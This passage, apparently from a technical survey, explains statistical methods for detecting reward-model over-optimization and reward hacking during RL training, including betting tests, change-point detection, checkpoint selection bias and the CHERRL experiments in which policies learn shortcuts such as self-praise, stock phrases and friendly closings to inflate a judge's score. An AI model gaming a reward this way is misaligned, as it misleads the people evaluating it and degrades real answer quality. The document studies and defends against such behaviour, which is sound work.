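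PPI++ has also failed in practice. On the MMLU-Pro biology questions, Fiedler gave it separate labels for each model, as the method requires. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four 95% intervals excluded the true difference. The four results are not independent, because they share the same questions and the same two models. They are still a reason for caution when a judge is barely better than chance, as both judges were on Gemma's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on any corrected score.

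Other methods estimate the judge's error rates explicitly. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It uses human labels to estimate how often the judge flags failures and how often it flags good outputs, then converts the limit on failures into a limit on flagged outputs. If the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good outputs, a 5% limit on failures becomes a 13.5% limit on flags. The test requires a flag rate somewhat below that, to allow for error in the estimated rates. It is less likely than PPI to confirm that a model meets the limit, but it shows developers what kind of mistakes the judge makes. The test would have been much more powerful if the judge's error rates had been known exactly.

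Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance, so the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved does not apply to the method. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when it treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels, but the plausible ranges then depend on a handful of observed failures, which may not include a policy's newest exploit.

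## Sequential tests and change-point detection across checkpoints

The tests described so far assume that developers fix the number of labels in advance and test once. But during a training run, developers test many checkpoints and often look at the labels as they come in. Suppose the gap never changes and developers test 40 checkpoints on independent samples, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Testing a single checkpoint after each of five equal batches of labels, instead of once at the end, also raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

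The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the checkpoints. Each of the 40 tests then has a 0.125% false-alarm rate and needs about twice as many labels for the same power. Developers must still choose the number of tests in advance, and each test uses only the labels from its own checkpoint. If the gap is 6 points above the acceptable level at five checkpoints in a row, with 200 labels each, probably none of the five tests will raise an alarm, although the 1,000 labels together would show the problem clearly.

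### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often developers look and whenever they stop. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Take the claim that the mean proxy–gold gap is at most 10 points. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a bet size λ before seeing each label. After the label arrives, the stake changes as follows:

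new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (dᵢ − 0.10))

Here dᵢ is the gap on output i, as before. If the claim is true, dᵢ averages 0.10 or less, so the multiplier averages 1 or less and the gambler cannot expect to profit. The stake must never become negative. The smallest possible gap is −1, so λ can be at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91. These are six invented labels with λ = 0.5:

| Output | Predicted chance of winning | Expert's verdict | Gap | Multiplier | Stake |
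|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Win | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 90% | Loss | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 70% | Win | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 80% | Loss | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 90% | Loss | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 60% | Win | −0.40 | 0.75 | 1.35 |

The average gap over these outputs is 28 points, but six labels are weak evidence and the stake has barely grown. If the same pattern kept repeating, the stake would pass 20 at the 59th label.

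To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the developers raise the alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. This works because choosing when to stop can't make an unfavorable game profitable. If the claim is true and the developers stop the first time the stake reaches 20, their expected stake when they stop is at most 1. It is also at least 20 × P, where P is the chance of ever reaching 20, so P is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, and it holds even if the developers check the stake after every label. Statisticians call such a stake an e-value. If the developers instead ran an ordinary test after every label, with no limit on the number of labels, they would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

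The number of labels needed depends on how fast the stake grows. Suppose the true gap exceeds the claimed limit by δ, and the gaps on single outputs have standard deviation s. For small δ, the best bet is about δ/s², and the logarithm of the stake then grows by about δ²/(2s²) per label. The average number of labels before an alarm is therefore:

n ≈ 2s² × ln(1/α) / δ²

When s is ½, detecting an excess of 8 points takes about 234 labels on average, and detecting an excess of 16 points takes about 59. A one-sided fixed-sample test with 80% power to detect an 8-point excess needs about 241 labels, and it uses all 241 even if the excess is 16 points. But the gambler doesn't know δ in advance, and a badly chosen bet slows the growth. The usual solution is to divide the stake among several bet sizes, so that the successful ones come to make up most of the total.

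### When drift begins partway through a run

Developers can carry one stake through the whole run to test the claim that the mean gap has stayed at or below 10 points at every checkpoint. The total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, but the test may be slow to detect drift that begins late. For example, the gap might be exactly 10 points at the first five checkpoints, with 200 labels at each, and then jump to 18. With the bet that suits an 8-point excess, the stake typically shrinks to about three millionths before the jump. It then has to grow from that level to 20 before the test raises an alarm.

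Change-point detection solves this by looking for a change that could have begun at any time. One method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It raises the stake back to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, then applies the next multiplier:

new value = multiplier × max(old value, 1)

This is equivalent to letting a new gambler start with a stake of 1 at every label and following whichever gambler is richest. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up all the gamblers' wealth instead. Both methods originally required known distributions before and after the change. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extended them to betting games that need much weaker assumptions, such as a known range for the data. In one example, they tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins over eight basketball seasons, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. Their method detected the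 team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

Here the false-alarm guarantee is instead a lower bound on the average run length, which is the average number of labels before a false alarm. Each label brings in one new gambler with a stake of 1, so if nothing has changed, the expected total after n labels is at most n. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 8,000, the average run length is at least 8,000 labels. A run of 40 checkpoints with 200 labels each also has 8,000 labels, and if false alarms arrived at a steady rate of one per 8,000 labels, the chance of at least one during the run would be about 63%.

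Shin and colleagues also describe a way to limit the total probability of a false alarm. Each gambler starts with a smaller stake, and the starting stakes add up to at most 1. In a training run, the policy changes only between the checkpoints that the experts see, so one new gambler per checkpoint is enough. With 40 checkpoints, each gambler starts with 1/40, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 20. These are approximate average delays for the jump from 10 to 18 points after five quiet checkpoints, assuming the best bet for that jump:

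| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Labels from drift to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler who happens to start when the drift does | 5% in total | 234 |
| One gambler who started five checkpoints earlier | 5% in total | 1,234 |
| A new gambler at each of 40 checkpoints | 5% in total | 522 |
| CUSUM with an alarm at 8,000 | One per 8,000 labels or fewer | 702 |

A stricter guarantee slows detection, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Multiplying CUSUM's threshold by ten adds about 180 labels to the delay. The threshold of 8,000 is conservative for CUSUM, and developers could lower it if they had enough earlier data to calibrate it. Without such data, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which is faster at the same threshold.

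At 200 labels per checkpoint, a delay of 522 labels lasts more than two and a half checkpoints, but developers don't have to wait that long. If the total has risen to 5, they can immediately order several hundred more labels from the current checkpoint. Adding labels because the result looks suspicious doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate here, though it would in an ordinary test. The labels that triggered an alarm tend to exaggerate the gap, because developers stopped when the evidence was at a high point. Developers should therefore measure the gap on a fresh sample.

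The richest gambler's starting point gives a rough estimate of when the drift began, which helps developers choose a checkpoint to return to. Dating the start of drift is harder than detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AI agents on this in six controlled training runs. General-purpose agents based on Claude Code often noticed the reward hacking, but some dated its start too early because of superficial signs, and others dated it after the shortcut had become dominant.

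### Early tests on language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses testing by betting to detect changes in a model's behavior. The test gives the same prompts to an original model and a changed one, and an automatic scorer grades both answers. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. Developers can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

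Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed Llama3-8B checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. It raised false alarms in less than 5% of comparisons of a model with itself. In a translation experiment, about 100 prompts were enough to distinguish two different models in nearly all trials.

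The experiments used scores from a toxicity classifier and a standard measure of translation quality, so they do not show how the test performs with expert labels. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that activates only on a particular phrase.

Developers often don't know what kind of change to expect. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a betting-based monitor that updates its hypotheses about what has changed as the data arrive. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. They tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors. Monitors that adapted usually detected changes faster than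 ones that tracked a fixed measure, and they could use as few as 30 examples from before the change for comparison.

Experts doing spot checks could use the same freedom. If they notice at the third checkpoint that the policy has started inventing citations, they can begin betting on that fault at the next label, but they must not count the citations that gave them the idea.

### SOLD and the choice of outputs to label

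Sequential tests also change which outputs are worth labeling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, worse, or about the same. Each prompt has an outcome of 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose a tolerance, such as 5 points. SOLD then runs four one-sided betting tests on the average outcome, two against each end of the tolerance range. Each test rejects its claim when the stake reaches 2/α, which keeps the total chance of a wrong decision to at most α.

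An LLM judge predicts the outcome of every prompt in advance, and an expert labels one prompt at a time. Each bet uses a prediction-powered estimate, which corrects the judge's average with the expert's label. If SOLD draws a prompt r times as often as uniform sampling would, the estimate from that label is:

average prediction + (outcome − prediction) / r

Neyman allocation is best for a sample of fixed size, but it can make a betting test much slower because it rarely labels outputs when the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so its prediction is close to 1. If the expert finds that only the old version is right, the outcome is almost 2 below the prediction. With r = 0.05, that label would lower the estimate by about 40. Every bet has to be tiny so that the gambler could survive such a result, even if it never occurs. If the new version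 truly beats the tolerance by 5 points, reaching a stake of 40 would take at least 2,900 draws on average. With r = 0.5, the minimum is about 290.

SOLD therefore gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Above that minimum, it chooses the probabilities that make the stake grow fastest. Zhou, Xie and Liu prove that, as α approaches zero, no test that bets on these estimates needs fewer draws on average.

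They tested SOLD by replaying evaluations whose labels were already known and revealing a label only when a method queried it. EVOUNA contains questions with answers from five systems, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which human annotators had marked as right or wrong. The judge combined two language models and agreed with the annotators on 95.1% of answers. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases. On average, four other methods that used the judge to choose prompts needed 1.28 to 2.75 times as many labels as SOLD, and uniform sampling without the judge needed 2.39 times as many.

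The second replay used pairs of model versions on MMLU-Pro, with the answer key in place of experts and Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Averaged over eight cases, the numbers of labels relative to SOLD were:

| Method | Labels relative to SOLD |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with the judge's predictions | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform sampling | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without the judge | 5.41 |
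| Neyman allocation | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation did worse than ignoring the judge. The judge was very accurate, so it was nearly certain about many questions, and Neyman allocation almost never selected them for labeling. In simulations, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the labels Neyman allocation needed in the hardest case from 1,426 to 2,743.

Most of the benefit came from combining the judge's predictions with a sampling rule that doesn't neglect any outputs. Uniform sampling with predictions is much simpler than SOLD and needed only about a third more labels. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) also found that uniform sampling sometimes beat more elaborate rules. They studied confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with a stated probability, contain the true value at every moment. To build one, developers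 run a betting test against every possible value and keep the values whose tests have not raised an alarm. These intervals narrow more slowly when some questions are rarely sampled, for the same reason.

SOLD's savings would probably be smaller in a spot check of chatbot answers. On multiple-choice questions, the two versions often choose the same option, so the outcome is 0 and no label is needed, but free-text answers nearly always differ. When Zhou, Xie and Liu simulated this situation with a 5-point tolerance, SOLD needed between 128 and 1,535 labels per decision.

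### Labeling only disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies even more heavily on identical answers. If two versions of a model give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the prompt contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. Running both versions on unlabeled prompts shows how often they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of prompts, their accuracy can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the developers can approve the update without expert labels once they have enough unlabeled prompts to be confident of the disagreement rate.

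If the disagreement rate is too high for this, Balachandran's method, DISCERN, labels a random sample of the disagreements and tracks the difference with a confidence sequence. The number of labels grows roughly as ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance, compared with ρ/ε² if experts label prompts without knowing where the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 10% of prompts, labeling only disagreements should therefore require about a tenth as many labels.

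Balachandran tested DISCERN mainly on pairs of image and text classifiers with known labels, and on 70 pairs of small language models fine-tuned for classification. With a 1-point tolerance, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits of harmless updates with too much disagreement for the zero-label check, the median number of labels was 327 with DISCERN and 2,906 with uniform labeling. In the main set of tests, DISCERN raised no false alarms on updates that were no worse than the old version, and it caught 98.6% of updates that reduced accuracy by at least 2 points.

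These results do not carry over to most chatbot training. The basic argument requires the loss to depend only on the model's prediction and the correct label, and Balachandran excludes preference losses and losses that come from a judge's verdict. Two checkpoints almost never write exactly the same answer to an open question, so ρ would be close to 1 and the method would save almost no labels. DISCERN could help if the policy has to give a short answer that an expert can mark as right or wrong, such as a diagnosis chosen from a list. Even then, a good judge can only influence which disagreements to label. In the MMLU-Pro replay, a version of DISCERN that labeled every disagreement it drew needed 6.65 times as many labels as SOLD.

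### Assumptions that fail during training

The policy changes at every checkpoint during training, whereas the simplest change-point model assumes one stable distribution before the change and another after it. A betting test can handle these repeated changes if it tests a fixed limit on the mean gap, because it requires only that the expected gap on each new output, given everything seen so far, stays within that limit. A confidence sequence for one fixed difference lacks this flexibility. When Balachandran made the data drift in sudden bursts, DISCERN's 95% intervals missed the moving average in 15.9% of streams. In a second comparison, restarting the intervals every 2,000 prompts reduced the miss rate from 15.6% to 6.5%.

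The limit can also be wrong if it is based on an estimated gap. In the invented run, the estimated gap at the fourth checkpoint was 10 points. If the true gap had been 14 points all along, a test against a 10-point limit would eventually raise an alarm even though the gap had not changed. It is safer to set the limit at the smallest gap that would change the developers' decision.

Prompts change too, because developers often move to harder tasks as the policy improves. If the reward model is less accurate on those tasks, the gap will widen even if the policy has learned no shortcut. Drawing spot-check prompts from one large, fixed pool avoids this. The draw should be random each time, since the test's guarantee depends on it.

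SOLD allows the judge to change between labels, as long as each prediction uses only earlier labels. But if developers retrain the reward model that defines the gap, they are measuring a different quantity, so they should start a new test with a new limit.

Gradual drift can go undetected for several checkpoints. Suppose the gap starts at the 10-point limit and widens by 1 point per checkpoint, and each checkpoint gets 200 labels. With the bet that suits an 8-point excess, the stake grows only after the excess passes 4 points. If a new gambler starts at each of 40 checkpoints, the alarm typically sounds at the ninth checkpoint after the gap crosses the limit, when the gap has reached 19 points. Smaller bets would detect slow drift somewhat sooner but sudden drift later. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, describes how to average detectors that suit different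 sizes of change. Training can also amplify a rare shortcut so quickly that the time between checks matters more than the choice of test.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one is a bad way to detect gradual drift. If every update passes a test with a 2-point tolerance, 20 updates could lower quality by up to 40 points even if every decision is correct. Balachandran calls this "bio-creep", a term from earlier work on approving changes to medical algorithms, and proposes sharing one error budget across all the updates. That limits the chance of wrongly approving an update, but small losses within the tolerance can still add up. Developers should therefore also compare each checkpoint with one fixed early checkpoint.

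Many programs will track several faults at once, which multiplies the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% with 40 faults, a fault's stake would have to reach 800 before its test raised an alarm. A less strict method, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below 5%. With 40 faults, it would flag five if each had a stake of at least 160. The method works even when the faults tend to occur together.

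### Choosing a checkpoint by its gold labels

Developers may also use spot checks to choose which checkpoint to keep. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets an independent, normally distributed gold estimate with the same standard error. The highest estimate will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors too high. This bias, called the winner's curse, is more than 6 points with 200 labels per checkpoint.

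If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let e be the standard error of each estimate and s the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true quality, with both normally distributed. For 20 checkpoints, the winner's score is too high by an average of:

1.87 × e² / √(s² + e²)

When s and e are both 3.4 points, this is 4.5 points. It is another case of regressional Goodhart, now with the experts' estimate as the proxy.

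*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning project whose developers had been choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on 36 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about ±16 points. When they tested on 500 samples, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The version they had ranked first was still the best of its group, but most of its lead had been noise. Selection inflates scores less on larger tests. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies public rankings of language models, estimates that selection inflated a score by 0.9 points in one example.

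Repeated selection on the same prompts makes the bias worse, because each new winner must beat a score that was already partly luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. After each round, the system kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing prompt-improvement tool. When GEPA started from a strong program and used 16 items, its own scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

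These experiments changed instructions, not model weights, and they used automatic scoring. But the same statistical problem arises if developers use expert labels to choose checkpoints, adjust the learning rate or decide which runs to abandon, because the labels then become another target. Models that survive many rounds of selection will tend to suit the particular prompts in the check and the tastes of those particular experts.

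An anytime-valid test remains valid if developers stop whenever they like, but not if they use labels to choose the most promising checkpoint and then count those same labels as evidence for that checkpoint. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing items from one round to the next, invalidates the guarantee.

To avoid selection bias, developers can choose a checkpoint, then have experts label a fresh sample of its outputs on prompts that played no part in the choice, and report only that result. If 20 checkpoints had 200 labels each, 200 more would add 5% to the total. Averaging the new labels with the chosen checkpoint's original 200 would bring back half of the bias. Developers who try to confirm one checkpoint after another until one passes need to count every attempt as a test.

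Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error came from the small sample and was still as large as a typical improvement. They also tried choosing the best candidate in each round on half of the items and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. This did not improve the final results, probably in part because each half was so small.

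If the same experts label both samples, a checkpoint that won by appealing to their shared biases will probably win again, even on fresh prompts, so it helps to use different experts for the confirmation.

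## Experiments where a model stands in for the human labels

How often developers should run spot checks depends on how fast the gap between proxy and gold scores widens. Measuring that speed takes more gold scores than human experts can supply, so most researchers use a large model in their place.

### The curve of gold quality

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called gold scores, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized policies against the proxies. Because gold scores required only computation, they could plot the gold and proxy scores throughout each run.

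Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the change in the average gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grew roughly in proportion to d.

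In the reinforcement-learning formula, gold quality peaks where the slope, α − β × log d − β, equals zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d. Take invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and suppose the proxy score rises by 0.3 for each unit of d. Gold scores are in standard deviations:

| KL divergence | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
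| 16 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| 225 | 15 | 4.50 | 0.44 | 4.06 |

Quality peaks at a KL divergence of 55, and by 225 it has lost 40% of its gain while the proxy score has doubled. The curve is so flat near the peak that a spot check could hardly locate the peak. With fresh prompts, detecting the fall from 0.74 to 0.70 would take about 9,000 labels per checkpoint, while the fall to 0.44 would take only about 170. The gap between the proxy score and quality is much easier to detect, but it widens from the start, even while quality is still improving.

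Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak in this example came at step 740, quality would have fallen to 0.44 by about step 1,500. On this curve, developers have plenty of time to notice the decline. Forecasting the peak is harder, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.09 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106.

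### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A few spot checks therefore provide too few labels to train a new reward model from scratch, though developers can add them to the original data. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap.

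Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, answers have normally distributed gold scores, and a policy learns about these scores only through M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers. The best of 2M normally distributed scores lies roughly √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so no policy can gain more than that, however far it moves. A separate argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations at a KL divergence of K. The lower of the two limits applies, and they are equal when K = log 2M, so a developer with ten times as much data should allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

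Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the training labels had no noise, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak gold quality. By that formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 90% as much quality as going from 3,000 to 30,000. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well. They trained no policies, using instead best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so their rule for the KL budget does not apply directly to a training run.

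In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as if training had been stopped early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up with open models and found that a strong enough penalty did prevent the decline, but significantly reduced quality. The two results are compatible, because a penalty that stops the policy before the peak would prevent the decline but lose some of the gain. Coste and colleagues got better results by training five reward models and either using the lowest of their scores or lowering the reward where the five disagreed. With either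 method, a penalty one twentieth as strong prevented the decline without a notable loss of quality.

### When the proxy is a language model judge

Newer experiments with LLM judges show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied judges that grade answers against rubrics. On a medical test, gold quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The proxy then climbed to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points, which means gold quality had fallen by only about 3 points, too little for a few hundred labels to detect. On a science test, gold quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

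Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as proxies and a 32-billion-parameter judge as gold. They used the gold judge's verdicts to give saved policies Elo ratings. With one trained 4-billion-parameter judge as the proxy, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's story to the final policy's about 85% of the time. With an untrained version of the same judge, the peak was lower but the rating at step 460 was higher, at 542. Comparing only the final policies would have hidden the benefit of training the judge.

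A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was also a poor guide to its value in training. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The result suggests that developers can't assume reward models with equal prediction error will withstand optimization equally well, though Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that they do. A high accuracy score before training therefore doesn't justify skipping spot checks.

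### Retraining the reward model

If fresh labels show that the proxy has drifted, developers can retrain it and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by applying the curve to each stage separately. If k equal stages cover a total distance d, the final gold gain is β × d × log k higher than in a single run. In the worked example, one long run to d = 15 ends with a gain of 0.44. Two stages of 7.5 would each end near their own peak and together gain 1.48.

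Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the proxy over four rounds, using a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, they collected gold preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it. In the first round, quality fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed above that level even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was much narrower. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every method they tried.

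The best method trained each new proxy on the preferences from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Training the proxy on only the latest preferences, or on a mixed sample of the same size, gave worse results, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps. Averaging the reward models from different rounds also did worse than the best method, at least with the smallest reward models.

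When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policies over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula offers one possible explanation, since if a stage runs so long that it lowers the gold score, adding more stages of that length lowers it further. Wolf and colleagues also point to the falling variety of the policy's outputs, which leaves later training few different outputs to learn from. Developers who discover over-optimization late should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint before training against a new reward model.

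The average gap between proxy and gold scores also did not show all of the remaining mismatch, so a developer who tracked only the two averages could miss part of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the scores, the mismatch first shrank and then grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

### CHERRL and the onset of a known shortcut

In a run with an ordinary reward model, nobody knows in advance which shortcut the policy will find, so it is hard to date the start of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known fault to the reward:

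proxy reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the rewarded feature, otherwise 0)

The clean judge, Qwen3.5-27B, grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score is used as the gold score. A second copy of Qwen3.5-27B detects whether the answer has the feature being tested. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). On each task they tested four features: particular words or phrases, a friendly closing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed structure.

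The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which two signals, each averaged over five steps, both reached their thresholds. The first signal is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, according to simple text-matching rules. To avoid relying on one arbitrary choice, they combined three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and reported the range of all 12.

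The policy learned the shortcut in six of the eight settings. The last column compares the odds that an answer contained the feature when it did the task well with the odds when it did not, over the first 60 steps:

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset step | Range of the 12 estimates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
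| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy tended to adopt a shortcut earlier when it often appeared in good answers. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, until the policy starts to benefit from the feature itself. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. Hacking did not appear in the other two settings (a friendly closing on VerInstruct and a fixed structure on HealthBench), perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

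Once a shortcut was established, it usually spread fast. In the HealthBench run with particular phrases, its share rose from 20% at step 93 to 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The fixed structure on VerInstruct spread far more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It may have spread slowly because it was hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the fixed structure only 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

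Changing the size of the bonus affected the onset more than the spread. On HealthBench, cutting the bonus for particular phrases from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the onset from step 91 to step 133. The rise from 20% to 60% then took 29 steps instead of 18. Raising the bonus to 1.0 brought the onset forward to step 70, and the rise took 20 steps.

The onset in CHERRL marks a change in behavior and does not by itself show a loss of quality. The proxy reward is the clean score plus the bonus, so the gap between them depends only on the bonus, and a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earned it. HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the shortcuts did harm. Training with the clean judge alone raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the two other shortcuts that took hold on HealthBench, the final scores were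 43.2, little or no gain over the starting model, and 44.4, about a third of the gain from training with the clean judge alone.

### The interval between checks

CHERRL suggests that the timing of checks can matter more than the number of labels in each. In the HealthBench run with particular phrases, the shortcut went from a fifth of high-scoring answers to three fifths in 18 steps. A check every 100 steps would have an 18% chance of falling within that window, and a check every 50 steps a 36% chance. Experts would probably see almost no sign of the shortcut at one check and find it in most of the high-scoring answers at the next, however many answers they labeled each time.

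Noticing a shortcut this common takes few labels. If it appears in 20% of high-scoring answers, a sample of 20 has a 93% chance of containing at least two cases, so 200 labels would be enough for ten such checks. Samples of 20 are too small to measure the average gap, since the 95% interval for a win rate near 50% would be about ±22 points. It makes sense to combine frequent small checks for new shortcuts with occasional large ones for the average, or to pool the small ones in a sequential test. The experts also have to recognize the shortcut, and a polite closing phrase may not look suspicious when it appears in only two answers.

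The CHERRL runs also support the earlier point that a series of clean checks is weak evidence that the next one will be clean. In both self-praise runs, checks at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 would all have come before the onset. In two other runs, the shortcut had taken hold before step 100.

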